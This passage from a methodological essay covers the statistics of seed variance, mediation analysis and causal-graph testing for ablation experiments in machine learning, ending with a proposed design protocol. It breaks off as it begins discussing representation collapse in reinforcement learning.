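A larger test set reduces only the uncertainty from sampling test items. If the standard deviation between training runs is 1 point and each arm has one run, going from 10,000 images to a million reduces the standard error of the difference from about 1.5 points to 1.4. In simulations by Knopov and Shvai with large variation between runs, 95% intervals based on test items alone contained the true difference only about 53% of the time. Averaging more runs did not fix this, because the calculation still ignored variation between runs.

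Statisticians call this mistake pseudoreplication. Krishnamachari describes it as having "one experimental unit, observed a million times". It is common in neuroscience, where researchers may record many cells from a few animals and count the cells as independent. In *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, Lazic (2010) found it in 12% of the papers in one journal issue and suspected it in another 36%.

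An ablation by Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, shows how misleading it can be. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model to decide whether an assistant should speak up in a group conversation. The model reasoned in writing before deciding. To test whether its decisions depended on this reasoning, they either cut the reasoning off halfway or replaced it with neutral filler. They then measured how much more often the filler changed the decision than the cut did.

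Three runs with the same reward and different seeds gave differences of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. When Mendi and Bent treated test conversations as the units, all three differences were statistically significant, including the negative one. Treating the runs as the units instead gives an average difference of 0.029 with a 95% interval from about −0.20 to 0.26, which is too wide to show whether the reward has a positive or negative effect.

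Prompts are the right unit when a claim concerns a single trained model. For example, Huang's evidence that five heads in GPT-2 small were specific to copying did not hold up on more prompts. Results for a single model can still vary a great deal. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that a connection's mediation score differed widely between similar inputs, and that resampling the prompts or changing the analysis settings produced different circuits. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that rephrasing prompts also changes the circuit, because different sentence templates tend to activate different parts of the model.

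All of this variation occurs within fixed models. Researchers who claim that a training method produces a particular circuit also have to allow for variation between training runs.

### The uncertainty of the eliminated effect

The eliminated effect is the total effect minus the controlled direct effect. Each of those two effects is a difference between two arms, so noise in all four arms affects the result.

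Suppose each arm has n independent seeds and results within an arm have standard deviation s. The average of each arm then has variance s²/n. The variances of independent estimates add up even when the estimates are subtracted, so the four arms together give 4s²/n. Taking the square root gives

Standard error = 2s/√n

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way. The multiplier is larger with few seeds, because the researchers also have to estimate s from the same runs. With s = 1 accuracy point:

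| Seeds per arm | Total runs | Standard error | Multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 1.15 | 2.31 | ±2.7 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.89 | 2.12 | ±1.9 |
| 16 | 64 | 0.50 | 2.00 | ±1.0 |

With three seeds per arm, an estimated eliminated effect of 2 points is compatible with zero and also with 4 points. A comparison of two arms has a standard error of √2 × s/√n, where s is the standard deviation across seeds and n is the number of seeds per arm. The eliminated effect is the difference between two such comparisons, so estimating it equally precisely takes twice as many seeds per arm. With four arms instead of two, that means four times as many runs.

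Many researchers repeat their main comparison but run each ablation only once. When the arms have different numbers of seeds, the standard error is s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + 1/n₃ + 1/n₄). Five seeds in each of the two main arms and one in each of the two ablated arms give a standard error of 1.55s. Spreading the same 12 runs evenly, with three per arm, gives 1.15s.

Percentages are even less stable. Suppose five seeds per arm give a total effect of 2 points and a remaining effect of 1 point when M is suppressed, again with s = 1. The researchers might report that the ablation eliminated 50% of the benefit. But that percentage is calculated by dividing by the total effect, which could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 3.3 points. Fieller's method, a standard way to calculate intervals for ratios, gives a range of about −100% to 118% for the percentage eliminated. With three seeds per arm and the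 same averages, the range is about −840% to 160%.

If the interval for the total effect includes zero, Fieller's method gives no finite range. Reporting the eliminated effect in points avoids this problem and also avoids the label "percentage mediated", which would be wrong if part of the eliminated effect is reference interaction.

### How much results vary between seeds

In 2018, Henderson and colleagues drew attention to seed variation in reinforcement learning. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier and colleagues, 2021) traced the sources of variation in benchmark results more generally. More recent measurements give realistic values of s for several kinds of training.

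In *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?*, Wei-Jung Huang (2026) trained three kinds of image classifier on three datasets, with 50 runs for each combination. Knopov and Shvai analysed 1,000 published runs of a small image classifier and 25 independently trained copies of BERT, an early language model. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a language model to reason in Greek and repeated one recipe with three seeds. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives a figure for reinforcement learning applied to language models. The last column below gives the eliminated effect calculated from each value of s.

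| Setting | Standard deviation between runs (points) | 95% interval with five seeds per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Nine image-classification settings | 0.13 to 0.69 | ±0.2 to ±1.3 |
| Small image classifier | 1.4 | ±2.6 |
| BERT on MNLI, a large test of inference between sentences | 0.2 | ±0.4 |
| BERT on RTE, a small test of the same kind | 6.1 | ±12 |
| Reasoning in Greek | 4.4 | ±8 |
| Reinforcement learning | about 5 | ±9 |

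Five seeds per arm would be plenty for some of these settings but nearly useless for others. *What Broke & Why* calculates that, with a standard deviation of 5 points, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds per arm and detecting a 2-point gain takes about 99. Detecting that a 2-point effect has been eliminated would take about twice as many, or roughly 200 seeds in each of the four arms.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained their Greek model three times with the same recipe, and it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a spread of 7.7 points. They had already spent weeks interpreting smaller differences between training datasets, and the repeated runs invalidated five conclusions they had written down.

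Three runs also give a poor estimate of s. For the Greek model, the 95% interval for s runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points. *PRIOR* (2026), which compared two ways of preparing a model for reinforcement learning, reports standard deviations of 0.19 points for one and 1.08 for the other, with three seeds each. The preparation with the smaller deviation might be more consistent, or its three runs might have been close by chance.

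Some outcomes vary much less than accuracy does. In all three runs, the Greek model's typical reasoning was entirely in Greek, and its median length stayed between 132 and 152 words. A few seeds may therefore be enough to show that a method changes the mediator but far too few to measure the effect on accuracy.

Networks with similar scores can give different answers to the same questions. Van der Wal and colleagues found that average accuracy was mostly consistent across seeds, but agreement on individual answers was moderate, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

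Comparing the best run from each arm of an ablation would largely measure luck on the chosen test images. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) examined several training configurations, with 60,000 runs of each. Among fully trained networks, those that did unusually well on one part of the test set were no more likely to do well on another part.

### Runs that succeed or collapse

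A standard deviation is a poor summary when most runs succeed and a few fail badly. If 30% of runs collapse, the chance that three seeds include no collapse is about 34% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). Researchers would need nine seeds to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one collapse.

Suppose successful runs score 75 and collapsed runs score 60. One collapse among three seeds lowers the average to 70, which would erase the method's benefit in the running example. If two arms each have three seeds and every run has a 30% risk of collapse, the arms will have different numbers of collapses about 65% of the time. An ablation could therefore seem to remove a large benefit even if it had no effect.

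This pattern occurs in real models. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes tasks that language models of a given size either solve reliably or fail entirely, depending on the seed. Larger models succeed more often. In the paper's own experiments, abilities appeared abruptly when a model learned the attention patterns the task required. Failures can also be rare. Van der Wal and colleagues identified two outliers among their 50 runs. Both were runs of the largest model and had sudden spikes in prediction error during training.

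A method might raise average accuracy only by making training runs less likely to collapse. Its mediator would then be something that keeps training stable, and the best runs would be no better than before. To detect this, researchers can define collapse in advance and report both the share of runs that collapse and the scores of the rest. Comparing only the runs that don't collapse can be misleading, because the seeds left in one arm may be easier than those left in the other.

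An exact permutation test does not assume that results follow a bell curve, so it is useful when some runs may collapse. It calculates how often randomly dividing the same results into two groups would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. With three seeds per arm, there are 20 ways to divide the six results into two labelled groups of three. Even if every run in one arm beats every run in the other, swapping the groups gives an equally large difference, so the two-sided p-value cannot be lower than 2/20 = 0.1. With four seeds per arm, the minimum is 2/70, or about 0.03.

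*Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports such a complete separation between two training methods with three seeds each. A t-test can give a much smaller p-value for data like these. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026), for example, compares network designs with three seeds each and reports one-sided p-values below 0.005. The t-test can give smaller p-values because it assumes that results are normally distributed, which three runs per arm are too few to verify. The assumption may be reasonable when the gap between arms is many times larger than the spread within each arm, but it fails if training runs occasionally collapse.

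### Why two p-values do not show mediation

A difference in significance is not the same as a difference in effect. Researchers sometimes confuse the two when they argue that M mediates an effect because the effect is significant with M intact but not without it. Each arm in the invented results below has three seeds and a standard deviation of 1 point.

| Comparison | Estimated effect (points) | 95% interval | p-value |
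|---|---|---|---|
| Method's gain with M intact | 3.0 | 0.7 to 5.3 | 0.02 |
| Method's gain with M suppressed | 2.0 | −0.3 to 4.3 | 0.07 |
| Eliminated effect | 1.0 | −1.7 to 3.7 | 0.4 |

The method's gain is statistically significant only when M is intact, but the two gains differ by just 1 point, which could easily be due to chance. This difference, shown in the last row, is the only result that tests whether suppressing M changed the method's benefit.

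*Estimation for Better Inference in Neuroscience* describes a well-known study with this flaw. In the study, researchers gave volunteers the hormone oxytocin and measured how much money they transferred in two games, one involving trust and one involving only risk. Oxytocin had a significant effect in the trust game (p = 0.04) but not in the risk game (p = 0.98). The researchers concluded that oxytocin specifically affects trust, without testing whether the two effects differed.

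The error is widespread. According to *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences*, Nieuwenhuis and colleagues surveyed more than 500 neuroscience papers in 2011 and found it in about half of those with a factorial design. The same paper found the error no less common a decade later in neuroscience studies that compared the sexes. Across the biological sciences, researchers who compared a treatment's effects in males and females tested the interaction only 29% of the time.

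### Testing for "no remaining direct effect"

Saying that M accounts for the whole benefit usually implies that the method does nothing once M is fixed. A non-significant controlled direct effect does not establish that the effect is zero. In the table above, the gain with M suppressed is not significant, but the true gain could be more than 4 points.

In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the effect is large enough to matter, rather than that it is zero. Before the experiment, researchers choose a margin δ, the largest remaining effect they would consider negligible. They test two hypotheses, that the effect is at least δ and that it is at most −δ. If they reject both at the 5% level, they conclude that the effect lies between −δ and δ. This is the same as checking that the entire 90% confidence interval lies between −δ and δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each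 of the two tests allows a 5% error on one side.

If the method's total effect is 5 points, a margin of 1 point might be reasonable. With three seeds per arm and s = 1, the 90% interval for the controlled direct effect is about ±1.7 points. Even an estimate of exactly zero would therefore not establish equivalence. The design formula of Knopov and Shvai gives roughly

Seeds per arm ≈ 17 × s²/δ²

for an 80% chance of success when the true effect is zero. After their correction for small samples, a margin of 1 point needs 18 seeds per arm, and a margin of half a point needs about 70.

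Knopov and Shvai's own example compared two training methods for detecting unfamiliar images, with two runs of each. The average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed by less than 0.006, which was within the equivalence margin of 0.01, but the 90% interval for the difference ran from −0.032 to 0.043. Knopov and Shvai estimate that such an experiment had only about a 3% chance of establishing equivalence. It would have needed about 12 runs per method if the methods were truly equal, or 42 if the observed difference was the true one.

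These estimates depend on s, so the researchers recommend a pilot with four to six runs per method. But when they simulated five-run pilots using the 1,000 image classifiers, about two-thirds underestimated the number of runs needed. Using a cautious upper estimate of s reduces this risk but requires more training.

### When a run is too costly to repeat

Training a large language model even several times may cost too much, and a design with four arms and 18 seeds per arm requires 72 runs. The alternatives all require fewer runs, but each adds an assumption or narrows the claim.

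Researchers usually compromise by repeating runs only on smaller models. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* compares designs at several scales but repeats the runs with different seeds only at one small scale. Researchers then have to assume that both the effect and the variation between seeds carry over to larger models, which they may not. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that the predictions of larger models with different seeds became more alike again late in training, while those of smaller models never did. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), the standard deviation between seeds was about 0.7 to 1.0 points for a model with 7 billion parameters and at most about 0.5 for one with 32 billion. Experiments on small models may therefore overestimate the variation between seeds in large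 ones, and small models may also lack the mechanism being studied.

Another option is to train one model partway and start all the arms from that checkpoint, repeating only the later stage. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) took a similar approach, resetting the upper layer of an existing language model 80 times for each mix of training data and then continuing to train it. This takes much less compute than training from scratch, but all the runs start with the same lower layers. The results apply to that checkpoint and might differ for another. If the mediator develops before the arms separate, the experiment cannot test how it develops.

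Researchers can also use the same seeds in every arm and analyse the differences within each seed. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, gives the benefit for two arms:

Paired variance = independent variance − (2/n) × covariance between the arms

If a seed that does well in one arm also does well in the other, the covariance is positive and a paired estimate of the difference is more precise. Sharma tested this in a simulated economy, comparing policies with and without a universal basic income. For most outcomes, the correlation between the two versions across 22 seeds was above 0.9. In one comparison, the 95% interval for the effect on wealth inequality was −0.097 to 0.018 with an independent analysis and −0.052 to −0.027 with a paired one.

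Neural networks may benefit less from shared seeds. In the comparison by Knopov and Shvai, test scores of networks trained by different methods correlated about equally whether the networks shared a seed (0.878) or not (0.876). Changing the method can alter the course of training or the order in which random numbers are used, so the same seed no longer produces matching runs.

Pairing the arms by seed also leaves fewer independent values for estimating the noise, because each seed provides a single eliminated effect. If all four arms are equally variable and equally correlated, pairing narrows the 95% interval only when the correlation is above about 0.71 with three seeds, or about 0.42 with five. If the correlation is negative, the paired estimate is less precise than one from independent runs.

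Training logs can also be used to narrow the interval, but by less. Wei-Jung Huang used prediction error early in training to explain some of the variation in final accuracy within each arm. With 50 runs per arm, this narrowed the interval in eight of nine comparisons, by at most 9%. With ten runs per arm, it widened the interval in all nine because there were too few runs to estimate the adjustment reliably.

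If researchers can train only one run per arm, they can estimate s, the standard deviation across seeds, from earlier runs of a similar system. The standard error of the eliminated effect is 2s. With s = 0.3, an eliminated effect of 5 points would have a 95% interval of about ±1.2 points, which is narrow enough to be useful. This assumes that the ablation does not make training less stable. Without a credible value for s, researchers can still report how the four networks differ, but they cannot estimate how much those differences would change if they retrained the networks.

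## Testing a whole causal graph

Researchers may have drawn the wrong arrows in a causal graph even if they ran enough seeds to estimate every arm precisely. The risk grows with the length of the chain, because each link is a separate claim that could be false. To test a chain, researchers need predictions that would fail if a plausible rival graph were true.

Suppose the researchers in the running example now claim that their method (X) makes features more diverse (M₁), that a network with diverse features depends less on an image's background (M₂), and that this raises accuracy on unseen images (Y). The proposed chain is X → M₁ → M₂ → Y. They measure M₂, background robustness, as the share of answers that stay the same when they swap the background. With the method on, diversity rises from 40 to 60 independent features, background robustness from 60% to 80%, and accuracy from 70% to 75%.

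### Three rival graphs

At least three other graphs fit the same increases:

- **Side effect:** X → M₂ → Y, and separately X → M₁. The method makes the network robust to backgrounds by some other means, and diversity is a by-product that affects nothing.
- **Separate effects:** X → M₁ → Y and X → M₂ → Y. Both mediators raise accuracy, but diversity does not affect background robustness.
- **Performance first:** X → Y, then Y → M₁ and Y → M₂. The method helps the network in some other way, and a network that performs well goes on to develop diverse and robust features.

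The side-effect graph is a realistic worry in language model research. GPT-2 has four attention heads that consistently attend from verbs to their subjects. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) points out that this attention pattern could be a consequence of the model's grammatical processing rather than its cause, so the pattern alone doesn't show that the heads handle grammar.

Correlations between the variables often cannot answer such questions. *Revisiting Equivalent Structural Models Through the Mediation Models' Markov Equivalence Class* (Cintron and Thoemmes, 2026) gives an example with one mediator. In the true graph, X has a weak effect on M (0.10), M has a moderate effect on Y (0.40), and X has a strong direct effect on Y (0.70), so the indirect effect is 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.04. A graph with the arrow between M and Y reversed fits the same correlations exactly as well,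 but its indirect effect, now from X through Y to M, is 0.65. A researcher who preferred the graph with the larger indirect effect would have chosen the wrong one.

Cintron and Thoemmes count 109 graphs without loops that fit three correlated variables equally well when hidden common causes are allowed. Randomising X rules out 104 of them. In the remaining five, X affects both M and Y, but M and Y may be connected by an arrow in either direction, by a hidden common cause, or by both an arrow and a hidden common cause. An experiment that sets only X therefore can't establish that M affects Y.

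Setting the mediators can distinguish the graphs. The table shows the accuracy that each graph predicts in four additional arms. For separate effects, we assume that two of the method's five points come through M₁ and three through M₂.

| Arm | Chain | Side effect | Separate effects | Performance first | Graphs the arm cannot separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X off, M₁ raised to 60 | 75 | 70 | 72 | 70 | Side effect and performance first |
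| X on, M₁ held at 40 | 70 | 75 | 73 | 75 | Side effect and performance first |
| X on, M₂ held at 60% | 70 | 70 | 72 | 75 | Chain and side effect |
| X off, M₂ raised to 80% | 75 | 75 | 73 | 70 | Chain and side effect |

Holding M₁ in one arm and M₂ in another separates all four graphs, which no single arm does. The respective accuracies would be 70 and 70 under the chain, 75 and 70 under the side-effect graph, 73 and 72 under separate effects, and 75 and 75 if performance comes first.

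Raising M₁ without the method is a less reliable test. If diversity helps only when the method is on, as in world C, accuracy would stay at 70 even though the chain is correct. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) describes an experiment of this kind. Researchers who thought induction heads caused an early, sudden change in training modified the network's design to imitate those heads.

Accuracy alone may not distinguish separate effects from the other rivals. If only 0.2 points came through diversity, holding diversity at 40 would give an accuracy of 74.8, which is hard to tell from 75. Measuring background robustness (M₂) in the same arm helps because it falls back to 60% under the chain but stays at 80% under all three rivals.

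### Feedback and time

The performance-first graph needs some care, because performance on the training images influences training, while accuracy on unseen images normally does not. Each update depends on the network's current training errors, so a network that does well early receives different updates afterward. Diversity may reduce those errors, and the smaller errors may then change diversity. Drawing both effects as arrows produces a loop, which the standard rules for causal graphs do not allow.

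*The Case for Time in Causal DAGs* (Reisach, Weichwald and colleagues, 2025) traces such loops to variables that don't specify a time. A headache at nine leads someone to take aspirin at ten, which relieves the headache at eleven. Without the times, "headache" and "aspirin" seem to cause each other. Since causes come before their effects, a loop is possible only if at least one variable covers several points in time, as "diversity during training" does.

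In the running example, researchers could measure everything halfway through training (early) and again at the end (late). With P for performance on the training images, the chain becomes:

- **Early:** X → M₁ early → M₂ early → P early
- **From early to late:** P early → M₁ late, and P early → Y by other routes. Each mediator's early value also affects its late value.
- **Late:** X → M₁ late → M₂ late → Y

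No arrow points backward in time, so the graph has no loop. It also allows diversity to improve performance early in training and performance to increase diversity later. Researchers can test the arrows separately by holding diversity at its baseline level during only the first half or only the second half of training.

They cannot easily do the same by statistical adjustment. Early performance affects both late diversity and final accuracy, so comparing networks with different late diversity mixes the effect of diversity with that of early performance. Adjusting for early performance would fix this, but would also remove any benefit the method produced by improving early performance. Imai and colleagues warn that the standard assumption for estimating indirect effects fails when the treatment affects a common cause of the mediator and outcome, even if researchers have measured that cause.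 *Causal Mediation Analysis with a Time-Dependent Mediator* (2026) simulates data with this structure, in which the mediator changes another variable that later changes the mediator.

Omitting the feedback arrow from outcome to mediator is also an assumption. *Continuous-time mediation analysis for repeatedly measured mediators and outcomes* (2024) states that the arrow's absence from its graphs means that past outcomes do not affect the mediator's future values. This assumption would rarely be safe for training.

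An arrow can also change sign during training. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examined a language model with 160 million parameters on the name task. At one stage of training, the model scored the repeated, incorrect name higher than the correct one by an average of 0.753. By the end, it scored the correct name higher by 3.790. Replacing the model's internal state at the second mention of the repeated name improved its answers at the early stage but harmed them at the end, so the arrow had changed from negative to positive.

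An arrow in a causal graph can also disappear during training. When Singh and colleagues cut the direct route from first-layer attention heads to the output of a fully trained network, accuracy fell by only 0.01 percentage points. In earlier checkpoints, those heads had helped reduce the error.

### Predictions from missing arrows

The missing arrows in a graph also imply predictions that can be tested without further intervention. If every pair of variables is connected, as in the 109 graphs above, there are no such predictions to test. The chain X → M₁ → M₂ → Y has arrows between only three of its six pairs of variables, so measurements could contradict it in several ways.

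The rule for finding these predictions is d-separation. Two variables are d-separated if every path between them is blocked, and they should then be statistically independent. Whether a path is blocked depends on which variables the researchers control for, meaning that they compare only cases with the same values of those variables. There are three patterns:

- **Chain, A → B → C.** The path is open, and controlling for B blocks it.
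- **Common cause, A ← B → C.** The path is open, and controlling for B blocks it.
- **Common effect, A → B ← C.** The path is blocked, and controlling for B, or for anything B affects, opens it.

In the proposed chain, the new method (X) affects background robustness (M₂) only through feature diversity (M₁). Among networks with equally diverse features, knowing which ones used the new method should therefore not help to predict background robustness. This prediction is false under all three rival graphs, because X affects M₂ directly in the side-effect and separate-effects graphs, and through performance (Y) in the performance-first graph.

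The chain also implies that X does not help predict Y among networks with equal background robustness. The side-effect graph implies this too, so checking it is less useful for finding the right graph.

Reversing every arrow in the chain leaves all its independences unchanged, so these measurements cannot show which way the arrows point. Randomising X shows their direction, because nothing else in the graph can then affect X.

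The common-effect pattern is less intuitive. Suppose a network has many independent features if it used the new method or had a lucky starting point. Across all networks, the method and luck are unrelated. But a network that has 60 independent features and did not use the method probably had a lucky start. Comparing only networks with the same number of independent features therefore makes the method and luck correlated, which undermines a common test of mediation.

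### Controlling for the mediator

Researchers often infer mediation when X predicts Y but stops predicting it once they control for M. This is weak evidence if M and Y share a cause.

In the invented results below, the method adds five points directly and diversity has no effect on accuracy. A network's starting point affects both its diversity and its accuracy.

| Starting point | Baseline: features | Baseline: accuracy | Method: features | Method: accuracy |
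|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlucky | 20 | 65 | 40 | 70 |
| Average | 40 | 70 | 60 | 75 |
| Lucky | 60 | 75 | 80 | 80 |

Two of these networks have 40 features, one trained with the method and one without, and both score 70. Another such pair has 60 features, and both score 75. Diversity mediates none of the method's benefit, but it appears to mediate all of it because networks with equal diversity score the same with or without the method. The networks trained without the method had luckier starts than their matches, and this exactly offset the method's direct effect.

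Conversely, if diversity did transmit all five points and luck still affected both variables, the same comparison could show a negative direct effect that does not exist.

Huber, Kloiber and Lafférs (2026), in *Testing Full Mediation of Treatment Effects and the Identifiability of Causal Mechanisms*, turn this weakness into a joint test. They ask whether X still predicts Y after controlling for M and for characteristics measured before the treatment. They prove that, under certain assumptions, it does not exactly when two conditions hold:

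- **Full mediation:** X affects Y only through M.
- **Exogeneity:** M and Y have no common cause that the researchers have not controlled for.

The assumptions are that X is effectively random, that it changes M, that Y does not affect M, and that no paths cancel exactly. The invented table violates the last assumption, so it would pass the test even though both conditions are false. Exact cancellation is unlikely in practice, but approximate cancellation would be hard to detect with few runs.

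If the test rejects, at least one condition is false, but researchers cannot tell which. If it does not reject, the data are compatible with both conditions. This result supports the conditions only to the extent that the test would have detected a violation.

Huber and colleagues estimated this with simulated data in which X raised M by 0.5 and each unit of M raised Y by 1. The table shows how often the test rejected at the 5% level.

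| Simulated situation | 1,000 cases | 4,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Both conditions true | 5.5% | 4.0% |
| Unmeasured common cause | 96.9% | 100% |
| Direct effect of 0.2 | 53.2% | 100% |

Even with 1,000 cases, the test failed about 47% of the time to detect a direct effect almost half the size of the indirect one. Few researchers could train 1,000 networks, and passing the test with ten runs would provide almost no evidence about a training method.

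The test also needs treated and untreated cases with similar mediator values. If every baseline network has about 40 features and every network trained with the method has about 60, no treated network can be compared with an untreated one that has a similar number of features. A method that reliably changes its mediator is therefore especially hard to test this way. Researchers can create the missing cases by setting diversity themselves.

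A rejection can be ambiguous, as one application by Huber and colleagues shows. In a randomised trial in rural Pakistan, therapy for depressed mothers increased their control over household finances seven years later. The proposed mediators were a grandmother's presence in the home and the quality of the mother's relationship with her husband. An earlier test by other researchers examined full mediation alone and did not reject the claim that the two mediators together explained the benefit (p = 0.654), but the joint test rejected its null hypothesis. The therapy may also have worked in other ways, such as by increasing confidence, or the mediators may explain the whole benefit while a trait such as resilience affects both them and women's financial control.

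If X is not randomised, the test can still provide evidence about full mediation. But it cannot detect a common cause of X and M, so passing the test does not show that the indirect effect can be estimated.

### Mediators measured by proxy

Researchers rarely measure the exact variable in their graph. For instance, a count of independent features is an estimate based on a limited set of images. Errors in this measurement can make a direct effect appear where none exists.

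Suppose that diversity transmits the whole benefit. The method adds 20 features, and each feature adds 0.25 points, for a total of 5. Within each arm, true diversity varies between runs with a variance of 36, and random measurement error adds a variance of 24. The reliability of the measurement is the share of its variance that reflects true differences:

Reliability = 36/(36 + 24) = 0.6

If researchers use linear regression to control for measured diversity, random error shrinks the estimated effect of a feature from 0.25 to 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 points. The results are then:

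Apparent effect through diversity = 20 × 0.15 = 3 points

False direct effect = 5 − 3 = 2 points

Training more networks would make the false estimate of 2 points more precise without correcting it. Measuring diversity on more images would help if the error comes from the choice of images. Researchers can also measure diversity twice, on separate sets of images. If the two measurements are equally reliable and their errors are independent, their correlation within an arm estimates the reliability. Dividing the apparent mediated effect by this reliability gives 3/0.6 = 5 points.

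Imperfect control has a similar result. If a penalty meant to hold diversity at 40 lets it reach 48, the extra eight features still add 8 × 0.25 = 2 points. A researcher who assumed the penalty had worked would report a direct effect of 2 points.

A proxy that captures the wrong thing is harder to correct for. A penalty might bring the feature count back to 40 by suppressing features that the network never used. Accuracy would stay at 75, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that diversity does not matter. A second measure that defines diversity differently, such as the number of features that affect the network's answers, could reveal the mistake.

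*Sudden Drops in the Loss* acknowledges a milder form of the problem. In its experiments, researchers encouraged or suppressed attention patterns that follow grammatical structure while language models were training. The paper attributes the effects to changes in the models' internal representation of grammar, but allows that the measured pattern may only be strongly associated with the representation responsible. This narrower claim is still useful because it locates the cause in the models' representation of grammar without depending on one particular score.

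### Rescue experiments and second methods

Geneticists who disable a gene often add back a working copy by another method. If the lost function returns, they can be more confident that disabling the gene caused the loss, and not accidental damage. Machine-learning researchers can run a similar rescue experiment by removing a mediator, then restoring it through unrelated means while the original intervention stays in place.

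In the running example, the researchers would train with the new method and a penalty that holds diversity at 40, and accuracy might fall to 70. They would then keep the penalty but add another task, such as predicting how far each image is rotated, and adjust its weight until diversity returns to 60. If accuracy returns to 75, lower diversity probably caused the drop. If accuracy stays at 70, the penalty's side effects are a better explanation, provided that the added task restored the right kind of features.

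The rotation task might also raise accuracy directly. To check this, the researchers can add the task to the new method without the penalty, while keeping diversity at 60. Accuracy should stay at 75 if the task has no direct effect.

Switching the penalty off also removes its side effects, so it is not a full rescue, but it does show whether the damage is lasting. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, models learned the suppressed behaviour immediately once training allowed it, so early suppression had not destroyed their ability to learn it. Some networks, however, can learn certain features only early in training, and a late rescue of those features will fail even when the proposed mediator is correct.

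Researchers can also hold diversity at 40 in a second way, such as by reducing the feature layer to 40 units. The penalty may slow learning, while a narrower layer has fewer weights. If both interventions reduce accuracy by the same amount at the same level of diversity, neither side effect alone convincingly explains the loss. If the method being studied has a separate ingredient that increases diversity, researchers could instead leave out that ingredient.

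Two methods can still share a side effect. For example, the penalty and the narrower layer might both make images harder to memorise. A rescue is better at excluding shared side effects, as long as the restoring task does not also reverse them.

| Objection | Experiment that addresses it |
|---|---|
| The penalty lowered accuracy by slowing learning | Hold diversity by a second method |
| Any way of limiting diversity also does other damage | Restore diversity while the penalty stays on |
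| The restoring task raises accuracy by itself | Add the task without changing diversity |
| The method never changed diversity | Measure diversity with and without the method |

### A protocol for the running example

1. **Draw the graphs.** Write down the chain and its three rivals with early and late values of each variable. State which arrows are missing and why.

2. **Choose the arms.** Arms A to D test whether the method works through diversity, while E to H test the rest of the graph and the most likely objections.

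| Arm | Method | Intervention | Accuracy if the chain is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Off | None | 70 |
| B | On | None | 75 |
| C | Off | Diversity held at 40 | 70 |
| D | On | Diversity held at 40 | 70 |
| E | On | Background robustness held at 60% | 70 |
| F | Off | Diversity raised to 60 | 75 |
| G | On | Penalty on an irrelevant property | 75 |
| H | On | Diversity held at 40, then restored to 60 by another task | 75 |

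3. **Check the manipulations.** Measure M₁, M₂ and training performance in every arm, early and late. In arms C and D, use a penalty that keeps diversity close to its course in the baseline run with the same seed. Set a tolerance in advance. If each feature is worth 0.25 points, a limit of 43 features in arm D leaves at most 0.75 points of benefit uncontrolled. If diversity exceeds the limit, treat the arm as a failed manipulation, not as evidence against the chain.

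4. **Add the controls.** In arm G, penalise the average value of the features with gradients as large as those of the diversity penalty. The final layer can offset a change in this average, so accuracy should hardly move. Tune the learning rate separately in each arm, then measure the mediators again.

5. **Name one primary contrast.** Use the eliminated effect with diversity at 40:

 (B − A) − (D − C)

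If the chain is right, this is (75 − 70) − (70 − 70) = 5 points. The result approximates the natural indirect effect because 40 is the untreated level.

6. **Fix the predictions before training.** The chain requires a clearly positive primary contrast, and background robustness in arm D must fall back to about 60%. If accuracy in arm D stays near 75, diversity is not the main mediator, and arm E can separate the side-effect graph from performance first. If accuracy in D lands between 70 and 75, report partial mediation. Claim full mediation only if the 90% interval for D − C lies within a margin chosen beforehand, such as one point either way.

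7. **Set the number of runs.** Estimate the standard deviation between seeds from a pilot, and plan with a cautious value. If that value is 0.5 points, six seeds in each of arms A to D give the primary contrast a 95% interval of about ±0.9 points. They also give a better than 80% chance of establishing that the remaining effect is within one point of zero, if it truly is zero. Three seeds are enough in arms E to H, where the predictions differ by five points. The total is 36 runs, plus the pilot and tuning.

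8. **Report every arm.** Include failed manipulations, collapsed runs and predictions that turned out to be wrong. If the primary contrast is positive, add an arm with diversity held at 50 to see whether the benefit grows steadily or stops at a threshold.

### A version for a small budget

The easiest test is to measure diversity and background robustness in networks that researchers have already trained with and without the method. If diversity does not differ, they can reject the proposed causal chain. If they saved copies of the networks during training, they can also check whether diversity rises before accuracy. An accuracy gain that appears before diversity rises must have another cause, although seeing diversity rise first would not prove that it caused the gain.

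The next step is to run arms A to D with three seeds each, for a total of 12 runs, on a smaller model if necessary. With a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the primary contrast has a 95% interval of about ±1.3 points. That is precise enough to detect a five-point eliminated effect, but usually not to show that no effect remains when diversity is held at 40. The researchers could claim that much of the benefit passes through diversity on this model if the penalty has no important side effects, but they could not claim full mediation.

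If they can run only one new arm, it should be arm D, and they should also measure background robustness. Of the new arms, D most directly tests whether the method needs the extra diversity it creates. Without arm C, they should say only that a drop in accuracy is consistent with the chain, and name the penalty's side effects as an untested alternative explanation.

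## Representation collapse in reinforcement learning: a proposed chain and its tests

Researchers have proposed a causal chain much like the running example in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. The agent's training data keep changing, because an improving agent reaches new situations and expects different rewards. According to the proposal, this makes the network's features less diverse. The network then loses plasticity, the ability to learn new things, and the agent's performance stalls or collapses:

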